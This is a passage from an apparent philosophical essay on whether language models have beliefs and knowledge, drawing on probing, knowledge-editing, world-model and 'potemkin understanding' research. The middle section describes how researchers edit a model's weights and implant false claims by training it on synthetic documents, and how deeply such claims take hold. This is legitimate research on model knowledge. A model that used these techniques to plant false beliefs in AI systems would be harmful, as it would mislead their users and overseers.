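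Another reason to doubt that the model believes anything about the mayor is that the company has frozen it. Grace Helton has argued that you believe something only if you can change your mind about it when you get strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still respond to what it reads in a conversation. If you paste in a report of the resignation, it may stop calling Okafor the mayor until the conversation ends. They suggest distinguishing what a model has stored in its weights, which doesn't change, from its temporary state while it processes a particular text, which does. By Helton's standard, the temporary state might be a belief even if the stored one isn't. This is plausible, although it would be odd if the model had no belief about the mayor until somebody asked.

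Williamson would also say that the probe can't reveal everything about the belief, for the reason he gives about tigers and schmigers. If another country had its own Larkfield with a Mayor Ruth Okafor, a model trained on the same words about her could be identical inside but have beliefs about a different woman. To know which woman a model's beliefs are about, you would have to look at where its training text came from. Still, the text's origin is the same on Monday and Tuesday, so the model can have the same belief on both days.

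Williamson can therefore accept that a probe, with some help, shows what the model believes, and even that the model believes everything it knows. But he can't accept that the probe has found the mental part of knowing and that the town hall supplies the rest. For him, that would be like showing that something is coloured and concluding that you have found one ingredient of its being red.

The probe can't settle the dispute about the burglar either. Suppose the model runs an agent that writes to Okafor for the mayor's signature and gets it on Monday but not on Tuesday. The probe's reading is the same on both days, so it doesn't help decide whether knowledge or true belief explains Monday's success.

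Even a probe and a local newspaper together wouldn't show that the model knew on Monday. If Okafor had been a famous footballer from Larkfield before she went into politics, the model might output her name just because it often appears near the town's name, as Obama's does near "Chicago". It would then be right by luck, and judging by Cheang and colleagues' results, its internal state might look much the same as if it had learned the fact from a report of her election. To rule this out, you could search the training text for such a report, or ask the model who ran against her and see whether its answers fit together.

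## Testing whether a model's answers fit together as a theory

If a language model outputs "Ruth Okafor" when you ask who the mayor of Larkfield is, you can also ask whether Okafor is a politician, who signs the town's budget, and who lost the last election. On the theory account, the model knows that she is the mayor only if this claim is true and belongs to a connected body of claims that has survived tests, predicts new cases and guides what the model does. Further questions can help show whether the claim belongs to such a body, and you can ask them without looking inside the model.

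| Test | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Who is Larkfield's mayor?" and "Who holds the office of mayor in Larkfield?" get the same answer | Whether there is one claim, and not just a response to one sentence |
| Consequences | The model also outputs that Okafor is a politician | Connection between claims |
| Contradictions | It never outputs that Larkfield has no mayor | Connection between claims |
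| Revision | When the mayor changes, it stops addressing budget letters to Okafor | Connection, and whether the model relies on the claim |
| Unfamiliar cases | Given a new rule that mayors can't sit on the water board, it works out that Okafor can't | Prediction beyond the training text |

A model that passes any of these tests also meets the account's requirement of surviving a test it could have failed. But even passing all of them wouldn't show that Okafor is the mayor. A model trained on a long novel about an invented town could do well on every question about the town's fictional mayor.

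Some tests are also easy to pass for bad reasons. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never contradicts itself, and a model may answer two wordings alike only because both appeared in its training text. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier tests of rewording, negation and questions that combine two facts. The list includes a 2023 finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 still had trouble with reversed questions.

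### Changing one fact and checking its neighbours

A more demanding test is to change one fact inside a model and see which other answers change with it. Researchers call this knowledge editing. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the example of the musician Prince, whose sister was the singer Tyka Nelson. Suppose, to fill in the example, that researchers edit a model so that it names the boxer Muhammad Ali as Prince's sibling. If the model's claims are connected, its answers should change as follows:

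| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Prince's sibling? | Tyka Nelson | Muhammad Ali |
| Who is Prince Rogers Nelson's sibling? | Tyka Nelson | Muhammad Ali |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Singer | Boxer |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Tyka Nelson | Muhammad Ali |
| Is Prince a sibling of Muhammad Ali? | No | Yes |
| Where was Prince born? | Minneapolis | Minneapolis |

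The last row matters as much as the others, because an edit that scrambled everything about Prince would also change the first five answers.

To see why an edit might fail to spread, it helps to know how one works. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how a model could store a fact such as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge. One of the small networks in its layers receives a list of numbers that stands for the bridge, and its weights turn this into a list that stands for being in San Francisco. Call the list for Prince *k* and the weights *W*, so that the network's output is *Wk*. If *v* is the output that would lead the model to name Ali, the simplest edit is

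W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying this by *k* gives *W′k* = *v*, as intended. For any list *j* that has nothing in common with *k* (*kᵀj* = 0), the output is unchanged. This keeps facts about unrelated people unchanged, but if Ali's list also has nothing in common with *k*, the edit doesn't change the model's answers about Ali's family.

Meng and colleagues published a more careful version of this method in 2022. The following year, Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a collection of tests like the ones in the table. They found that the editing methods of the time didn't change related answers consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

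A failed edit may show only that the edit was crude, not that the model stores facts in isolation. If a librarian corrects one copy of an encyclopedia, the old entry remains in the other copies. But if a model still names Tyka Nelson as the sibling of Paisley Park's founder because it stored that fact separately, then its two answers agreed before the edit without either depending on the other. The theory account requires more connection between answers than that.

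By 2025 the results were better, at least for one method. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) measured how deeply a model had absorbed an implanted claim. They tested whether the claim affected answers several logical steps away, whether the model kept to it when challenged or told to scrutinise it, and whether a probe gave the same result for it as for claims the model had learned normally. On the first test, a model that had absorbed the claim that Larkfield has two million inhabitants should give a high estimate of how many dentists work there. Prompting and direct edits to the weights did badly, but training the model on many documents that another model had written to be consistent with the claim often did well.

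This makes sense on the theory account. The documents would mention the claim alongside its causes and effects, so the model would learn the claim and how it connects to them, whereas an edit to the weights supplies only the claim.

Even the documents worked poorly for claims that conflict with basic facts about the world. Slocum and colleagues found that these claims were brittle and that probes could distinguish them from what the model had learned normally. They count this as a limit of the method, but it may reflect well on the model. If a model's claims are well connected, it should resist a new claim that conflicts with many of them, as a person would resist the claim that Paris is in Brazil.

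This kind of resistance also makes it harder to say what counts as a correct revision. If Ali and Prince were full brothers, at least one of them would have different parents from the ones the model has stored, but the edit doesn't specify which. Quine made the same point about failed predictions, and this ambiguity may be why the tests stay within a step or two of the edited fact. Researchers were still working in 2026 on getting a single change to spread correctly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scores models on much the same list of tests, including logical consequences, aliases and two-step questions, and also checks that an edit doesn't delete other correct answers, such as a second sibling.

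### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Editing shows whether a model connects particular facts. It doesn't show whether the model has found a general law that explains them. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a subject where everyone agrees on the law. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers much else:

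F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, wrote each as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer to predict what came next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it hadn't encountered. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

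The researchers then tested whether the transformer had a world model. People often use this term loosely for an internal representation that matches the structure of something and helps to predict it. Vafa and colleagues define it as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. In their simplest example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it at position 2. A system that has learned the world model should treat the two sequences alike, even in a new task.

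They tested this by making up new tasks. In each one, they labelled every position 0 or 1 at random, trained the model on a few labelled sequences, and looked at how it labelled others. They used two measures:

- respecting states: P(same label | same position)
- distinguishing states: 1 − P(same label | different positions)

They rescaled both so that 0 means the labels carry no information about position and 1 means a perfect score. A transformer trained on the five-position line always picked a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. In Othello, the top choice was legal more than 99 per cent of the time, and the corresponding scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which would be a natural shortcut for a program trained only to predict the next move.

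For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the sun and planets. Again, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its answers. In five different samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was

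F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which implies that a planet's distance from its sun makes no difference. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, its predictions led to Newton's law every time.

These results are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a single underlying law, but weaker evidence that the models had learned nothing general. In Othello, a transformer with no previous training did about as well as the trained one at respecting states and better at distinguishing them. But the trained one correctly identified which player had more pieces on the board 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one, so learning to predict moves had evidently taught it something useful about the board.

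Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so a model could have failed because it didn't recognise the problem, as a person who knows Newton's law might.

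### Kepler's theory and Newton's

Part of the original failure came from how the researchers had encoded the positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Before training, the model's representations of neighbouring bins were no more similar than those of distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud in the model's internal state, and a model that can't represent distance accurately can hardly work out a force that depends on it.

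Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse from the model's internal state almost perfectly, but could read the force less well. With only two, the probe could read the force better than the shape.

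Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

and acceleration depends on the distance from the sun. A model with only two positions has little else to go on, while a model with 100 can fit a curve through them and extend it. The curve-fitting models actually predicted more accurately, since fitting many points makes small errors matter less.

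So training a transformer to predict can lead it to represent forces if the set-up is right. But Liu and colleagues found the forces with probes, which doesn't show that the model would apply Newton's law to a new task. They also had to know what to look for.

They conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, because a world model should capture the mechanism behind the data. This is a reasonable standard for whether a model understands gravity, but knowing where a planet will be doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Kepler's theory was connected, it made correct predictions, and astronomers relied on it. If Kepler knew where Mars would be next month, he knew it without Newton's law. On the theory account, a model that fits ellipses could know the same thing, if it also relied on its claims in the way the account requires. It wouldn't know why Mars would be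 there, or what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy.

### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

A model can also state a general rule correctly and fail to apply it. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, and it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said that it didn't.

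They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Their explanation starts with why exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people make only a few of these mistakes. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

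More formally, let *f*\* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept, and let *H* be the set of ways in which people sort them. A set of questions is a "keystone" if *f*\* is the only member of *H* that answers them all correctly. A person who passes must then understand the concept. But a language model may sort examples in a way that isn't in *H*, and could then pass every keystone question and still be wrong about other examples.

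To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still often failed to use it:

| Task | Average failure rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
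| Write an example | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Change something so that it is or isn't an example | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 |

Guessing would get half of the questions in the top row right, so the researchers doubled the error rate there so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time.

On the theory account, these failures are evidence that the definition isn't connected to its instances, and that the model doesn't rely on the definition when it writes or judges. They don't bear directly on facts like who the mayor of Larkfield is. Mancoridis and colleagues distinguish concepts, which involve general rules, from single facts such as Lincoln's year of birth.

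They also tested whether models contradict themselves. They asked each model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which generate reasoning before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1's answers were much more consistent than accurate. It did no better than average overall at using concepts, with rates of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52 for the tasks in the table.

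o3-mini does less well on a further test. The researchers had each model write new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade its own answers, including some that it had made wrong on purpose. The average failure rate was 0.62, and o3-mini's was 0.66. They call this a lower bound on how often models misunderstand, since a model could also wrongly approve a bad answer. But the test counts any slip in answering or grading as a misunderstanding of the concept. In one example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marks this answer wrong. That is inconsistent, but people who understand what a third cousin is also make mistakes like it.

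The newest models in these tests date from around the beginning of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with later ones. The low rates of self-contradiction for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are some reason to expect later models to be more consistent, but we can't infer from them how often later models still misapply a definition they can state.

### One mechanism for thousands of sums

There is also evidence that training can replace many separate facts with one compact mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they look for structures inside models that make such connections. The most basic is a single internal feature that represents one thing under many descriptions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When they fixed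 it at ten times its normal maximum, the model responded that it was the bridge, which shows that the feature affects its output.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. The transformer first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on the rest of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. This happened only when the researchers penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

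When they examined the trained network, they found that it treats numbers as angles. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their sines and cosines using the rules for adding angles, and then gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

S(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over five values of *k*. The right answer gets the highest possible score, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998 in the example above, which is too close to be safe. Larger values of *k* separate neighbouring numbers better, but they create new near misses. With *k* = 2, the answer 70 also scores 0.998, but with *k* = 1 it scores about −1, so adding the scores together rules it out.

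This comes close to what the theory account requires. One mechanism connects thousands of sums and gives correct answers to sums outside the training set, and the network's outputs depend on it. But the network only adds, and addition, unlike facts about mayors, follows an exact rule.

Large models are messier. Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at about 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. Together they give the right answer. In other cases, the mechanisms conflict. Researchers have found one that correctly checks whether an argument is valid, but others that respond to how plausible the statements are can override it.

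Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of models that mattered only for particular inputs. The models got worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions without a source to consult, but mostly kept their ability to reason logically. This suggests that much of what a model uses to recall a fact, such as a mayor's name, is separate from what it uses to draw conclusions. The two could still work together, as a person's memory and reasoning do, but finding an elegant mechanism for reasoning wouldn't show that the stored facts are connected.

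Beckmann and Queloz also doubted whether models could find a new rule on the spot. They cited ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. This evidence is out of date. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a score of 97.5 per cent on the first version of ARC. Models may have trained on many similar puzzles by then, but a score that high makes it hard to argue that they can't apply a rule to cases they haven't met.

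### How consistent are people?

If knowledge required perfectly consistent beliefs, hardly anyone would know anything. The philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he still knew a great deal about Princeton. People also misapply definitions and laws that they can state. Psychologists have found that many students who have taken physics expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving.

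So it would be unfair to deny that a model knows who the mayor is because it contradicts itself about something else. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this comparison. They accept that people misunderstand things, but think they do so predictably, as the students with the curved tube seem to. We can therefore infer more about what else a person will get right from one correct answer than we can from the same answer by a model. If that is so, we can hold people and machines to the same standard, but we need to ask the machine more questions before deciding that it meets that standard.

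How many more depends on how different the models' mistakes are from people's, and the evidence on that is thin. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tests to a comparison group of people. They looked at examples of the models' mistakes and judged that nobody who understood the concepts would make them. Their judgment is convincing for the rhyme, but less so for game theory, where somebody can recite the definition of an equilibrium and still fail to find one.

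Beckmann and Queloz suggest a different contrast. They accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but think people can override them and try to explain many things with a few principles. Lewis, for example, concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly north-east to south-west once he put his three beliefs together. A language model may also correct itself when you point out a contradiction, but unless somebody retrains it or the system saves a note, it may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

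This matters less for some claims than for others. The theory account requires a claim to have enough connections for a mistake in it to show up somewhere. The claim that Okafor is the mayor is connected to claims about her election, her duties and who held the job before her. A model's failure to write a haiku has no bearing on these.

But even requiring consistency among closely related beliefs may be too strict. Lewis was right that the street and the railway were roughly parallel, and it is natural to say that he knew it, although it conflicted with two of his other beliefs about them. A better test might be which belief someone keeps after noticing the conflict. Lewis kept the true one and gave up the other two. To test a model this way, one could show it a contradiction among its own answers, vary the wording, challenge each side in turn, and see which answer it keeps. A model that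 drops whichever claim is challenged would fail, even if its first answer was right.

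## Instrumental knowledge: a weaker kind for machines

Most people who ask a chatbot a question just want the answer, and they can use it even if the chatbot would abandon it when challenged. In the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that language models have a kind of knowledge suited to this use. She calls it *instrumental knowledge*, and it consists in using an instrument reliably and successfully for a defined task.

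The idea comes from Paul's earlier work with the psychologist Ilker Yildirim. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) granted that language models have instrumental knowledge and asked how it relates to the knowledge people have. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the article in 2024. Later that year, in a lecture to neuroscientists, *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, Paul (2024) suggested that a language model has a certain type of mind as well as a certain type of knowledge.

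### A chatbot and a garden

Paul's example is a chatbot that tells somebody where the Koraku-en garden is. Suppose a visitor to Japan asks, and the chatbot correctly answers that it is in Okayama. Paul uses two further notions, *instrumental belief* and *proper use*. One way to fill them in for this example is as follows:

- The chatbot has an instrumental belief that the garden is in Okayama if it has this information and can use it for its task, which is answering questions. It doesn't have to feel sure of anything.
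- It uses the information properly if it answers the way the task requires.
- It has instrumental knowledge if it uses the information properly, the answer is true, and it reliably gets such answers right.

Proper use takes more than producing the right word. Tokyo also has a famous garden called Koraku-en. If the visitor has said she is in Tokyo for the afternoon, the answer "Okayama" is true of one of the gardens but would send her several hundred kilometres from the one she wants.

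Paul doesn't want to say that a thermostat knows how warm a room is, although it has information about the temperature and uses it reliably. Yildirim and Paul's 2023 article already gives a reason not to, because it requires a system with instrumental knowledge to respond successfully to "an appropriately wide range of prompts". A thermostat responds only to temperature, by turning the heating on or off. Yildirim and Paul also think that a language model works out from the text which task it faces. The abbreviation "TL;DR" signals that a summary should come next, and an English sentence followed by a French one suggests a translation. A model that picks up on these signs will predict the next word better. A thermostat has only one task, so it never has to work out which task it faces.

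This excludes thermostats but leaves open how wide the range has to be. A pocket calculator gives correct answers to billions of different sums, and most people wouldn't say it knows any of them. Paul could reply that these sums are all one task, but then chess programs don't know anything either, however well they play, which is a stricter conclusion than Dennett's.

### Worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul call the ordinary human kind *worldly knowledge*, and say it is the kind philosophers were trying to define. In their account, people have it because they use world models, which are simplified representations of cause and effect that keep the structure of the real things. For example, you know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because you have a model of how objects move when you push them or let them go.

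Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly answered eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases are, given which words tend to occur together. This would work well for common phrases and less well for rare ones. Newer models may well get both questions right, but the example shows how a system could give a correct answer about balancing without representing anything about balance.

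Translation may be a purer example of instrumental knowledge. Most progress in machine translation has come from better statistics about how words and phrases correspond, not from programs that analyse meaning. Yildirim and Paul think a model could plausibly translate well with very little worldly knowledge.

Paul (2026) proposes that worldly knowledge comes from causal contact with the world. A visitor to the garden Koraku-en has had such contact, but a chatbot hasn't. Yet many people who know that the garden is in Okayama have never been there. They read it in a guidebook, whose author had been there or had read another guidebook. A chatbot's answer is also causally connected to the garden, because people visited it and wrote the text used in training. If this indirect contact is enough for worldly knowledge, then a language model has it too, and if it isn't, then nobody alive has worldly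 knowledge that Elizabeth I died in 1603.

Paul could answer that the reader of the guidebook has been in other gardens and cities, and understands the book through them. That is a real difference between her and the chatbot. But it means the causal contact can be with something other than the thing known, as long as it gives the knower a model of the world that she can use to understand what other people tell her.

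### Do language models lack world models?

Paul thinks current models lack world models. Yildirim and Paul were more cautious in the earlier article. They wrote that it took "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover the causal structure of the world, and then considered whether anyone had evidence that the models do this.

A language model might learn how the world works because its weights are too small to store all its training text, so training has to compress the text. One good way to compress a million descriptions of falling objects is to store how objects fall. But there are many ways to compress a text, and a model may find one that has little to do with physics.

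The Othello experiment was Yildirim and Paul's main evidence that a model can find the right one. They also discussed a model that Meta's researchers trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Researchers could use the model's internal state to tell roughly which parts of a protein touch when it folds, although the model had received only the sequences. Results from ordinary language were weaker. One group compared how similar colours look to people with how similarly language models represent the colours' names, and found a correlation of only about 0.2. Yildirim and Paul thought this was telling because colour is a simple domain that people write about a great deal.

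They also warned against generalising from Othello, where the model trained on more than a million examples from a very small world. Every square in that world had its own token, but nobody can list all the parts of an everyday setting such as a kitchen in this way.

Lupyan (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, is much more optimistic about learning from text. Languages contain abstractions that many generations have worked out together. When you learn the word "sibling", for example, you learn a way of grouping people that you didn't have to invent. Lupyan concludes that a powerful enough learner, human or artificial, gets a compressed model of the world from language, including many of the causal structures behind human thought. This is a good reason to think that language contains a model of the world that can be learned, but only tests of a particular system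 can show whether that system has learned it.

The Othello experiment and the work of Liu and colleagues on orbits are evidence that some models have world models. Vafa and colleagues' results make it doubtful that a model has a single world model it uses for everything. Together, these findings fit a system that has partial models of some subjects and uses them in some tasks but not others.

Yildirim and Paul had allowed for this. They held that instrumental knowledge can include more or less worldly knowledge, and that a system will balance the resources a detailed world model takes against what its task requires. People do this too. You can tell at a glance that a stack of plates is about to fall without working out where each plate will land. If so, Paul doesn't need the premise that models lack world models. She can use her account to describe what a language model knows in subjects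 where it has no world model, and still allow that it knows more in subjects where it has one.

### Maps and traffic lights

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything* (a 2024 reply to Yildirim and Paul), deny that language models have even the weaker kind of knowledge. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People know things, and they make and use such tools because they have places to go and debts to pay. Goddu and colleagues think a language model is a tool in the same sense. It performs our tasks, not its own, and its answers count as true and relevant only by our standards.

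Being a tool doesn't rule out knowledge. Customs officers use sniffer dogs for a purpose that means nothing to the dogs, but a dog that sits down next to a suitcase may well know what is inside. The dog differs from the map because it wants something, such as the reward for sitting down. So the argument depends on another claim Goddu and colleagues make, that language models have no goals and do nothing. That claim is harder to accept about coding agents than about the chatbots of 2024. Goldstein and Levinstein left open whether such agents have desires.

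Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction can't lead to an understanding of causes. Suppose the light on your wall turns green, yellow, red, then green, yellow, red again. You can predict that green will come next, but you may not know that a traffic light outside is producing the colours, or that they would stop if somebody switched it off. Goddu and colleagues cite evidence that children get the concept of a cause from their own and other people's actions. They add that psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" for something like this. A rat has instrumental knowledge when it has learned that its own action, pressing a lever, brings food. They think guessing the next word is nothing like learning what your own actions do.

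They are right that watching the wall isn't enough. A traffic light and a lamp with coloured filters could produce exactly the same sequence, so you couldn't work out which is there just by watching. But a language model's training text, unlike the lights on the wall, contains many reports of what happened when people did things, such as the lights vanishing during a power cut. Someone who read these reports could learn what the lights depend on without touching a switch, as most of us have learned that smoking causes cancer without running an experiment. Goddu and colleagues could say that we understand such reports only because we have acted ourselves. That may be true of people, but they would need a further argument to show that nothing could understand the reports in another way.

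Yildirim and Paul published a response that defended new ways of characterising and acquiring knowledge. Their original article already took this position, describing the present as a "Kuhnian moment" in which a basic concept is changing, as concepts of space and time changed with Einstein. On this view, instrumental knowledge is supposed to differ from what we have always called knowledge, so the difference is no objection to it. But there has to be a reason to use the same word for something new. Novelty isn't enough, since calling a map knowledgeable would also be a new use of the word, and nobody thinks that would be an improvement.

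Shanahan had earlier written that "a bare-bones LLM does not really know anything", because it only predicts sequences. Readers took him to mean that chatbots can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says that he wishes he had been more careful, and that he is interested in the use and misuse of words, not in the metaphysics of what a language model really is.

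### Libraries and librarians

We say that librarians know things, but we don't say that of libraries, even though they are full of information. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, thinks that language models belong in the same category as libraries. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which she wrote with three colleagues, calls the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They see large models as a new technology for passing on what people have found out, like writing and print before them. If they are right, the visitor who asks the chatbot about Koraku-en learns from the people who wrote about the garden, and the chatbot passes their information on to her.

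A library only holds texts that somebody wrote, while a language model produces new ones. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald begin by arguing that this difference isn't a serious problem for the library view. A new sentence can get its meaning from the human sentences it is built from. If you cut up a newspaper and draw the words "The mayor resigned" out of a hat, the words still mean what they meant in the newspaper.

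Lederman and Mahowald think a different case, which they call novel reference, is a problem. Suppose a coding agent finds a fault that no person has noticed, calls it "the Heron bug" in its notes, and reports three hours later that it has fixed the Heron bug. The name refers to that fault, but nobody had used it for the fault before, so its reference can't have come from the training text. When a person makes up a name, it refers to something because she intends it to. If language models also have beliefs, desires and intentions, we can explain their new names in the same way.

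Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that this settles the matter. They point out that the explanation is available to anyone who accepts roughly Dennett's standard for having beliefs and desires, and that very simple creatures could meet this standard. They don't claim that language models are conscious or intelligent.

Gopnik's side could reply that a ticketing program also produces new names for new things when it labels each new fault with the next number. "Fault 4471" refers to a particular fault because the company decided to number its faults, not because the program intends anything. Perhaps "the Heron bug" refers to something because people have a general practice of naming what they find, and the agent's designers built it to produce text that follows that practice. This is less convincing than the ticketing case, because nobody decided that the agent would name faults or which ones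 it would name. Still, the reply shows that producing a new name isn't enough to establish an intention.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues in the opposite direction. It argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning. People can still get knowledge from these outputs. If this is right, the chatbot hasn't made a claim about Koraku-en, but the visitor can learn from its output where the garden is, just as she could learn from footprints which way somebody went. Both arguments connect meaning with intention. Someone who finds it obvious that "the Heron bug" refers to the fault will therefore doubt that language models lack intentions, while someone who is sure they lack them will deny that the name refers to anything until a person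 reads it.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "the model" is. The file that contains a model's weights does nothing until a program runs it, much like an unattended library. An agent that searches the web, compares what it finds and decides that it needs another source does something closer to a librarian's job. So one could agree with Gopnik about the file and with Lederman and Mahowald about the agent. But a librarian can refer to a book without knowing what is in it, so being a librarian isn't sufficient for knowing the answer to a particular question.

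### How often does it have to be right?

Instrumental knowledge requires reliability, so the account needs a standard for how reliable a system has to be, and exam results are a natural place to start. According to *Large language models for neurology*, GPT-4 correctly answered 82 per cent of 1,956 questions like those in the American neurology board exam, compared with 66 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. On the Spanish specialist exam, GPT-4 scored 81.8 per cent, which put it seventeenth among 120 neurologists.

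GPT-4 is now an old model, but it's still worth asking whether it knew the answers it got right. Some of them may have been guesses. If each question has four options, and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, then a score of 82 per cent means that it knows *k* of the answers, where

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.82,

so *k* is 0.76. The score doesn't reveal which answers these are. We say that a neurologist with the same score knows most of the answers because we assume that she can often tell which ones she is unsure of.

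A program that told every ticket-holder in Williamson's lottery that they will lose would almost always be right, but it wouldn't know that your ticket will lose any more than you do. So no percentage of right answers is always enough for knowledge, unless instrumental knowledge is so weak that this program has it.

How reliable a system is also depends on which questions we count. Suppose a chatbot can correctly locate 99 of 100 famous Japanese gardens but only 60 of 100 obscure ones. It is 99 per cent reliable about famous gardens but 79.5 per cent reliable about all 200. If knowledge requires being right nine times out of ten, the chatbot knows where Koraku-en is when we count only famous gardens, but not when we count them all. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects any account of knowledge in terms of reliability.

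Paul has an answer, because for her the task is defined in advance. If the chatbot's task is to help tourists find famous gardens, then famous gardens are the ones to count. We judge other instruments the same way. A kitchen scale is reliable for flour but useless for gold dust. But people define the task and can redefine it. The chatbot could then stop knowing where Koraku-en is, even though the garden, the chatbot and its answers are all the same. It would be more natural to group answers by how the model produces them, for example by putting facts it learned from reports in one group and names it merely associates with a place in another. That would require looking inside the model, which Paul's account seemed to let us avoid.

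A system can also become more reliable by declining to answer. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models in 2025, on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA that it had chosen because earlier models found them hard. The percentages were as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The older model, o4-mini, got slightly more questions right, but only 24 per cent of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46 per cent (22 out of 48) for the newer one. If you had to act on an answer, the newer model would be the better choice, though you would be unwise to trust either. These questions are much harder than the ones most people ask, so the figures don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in normal use.

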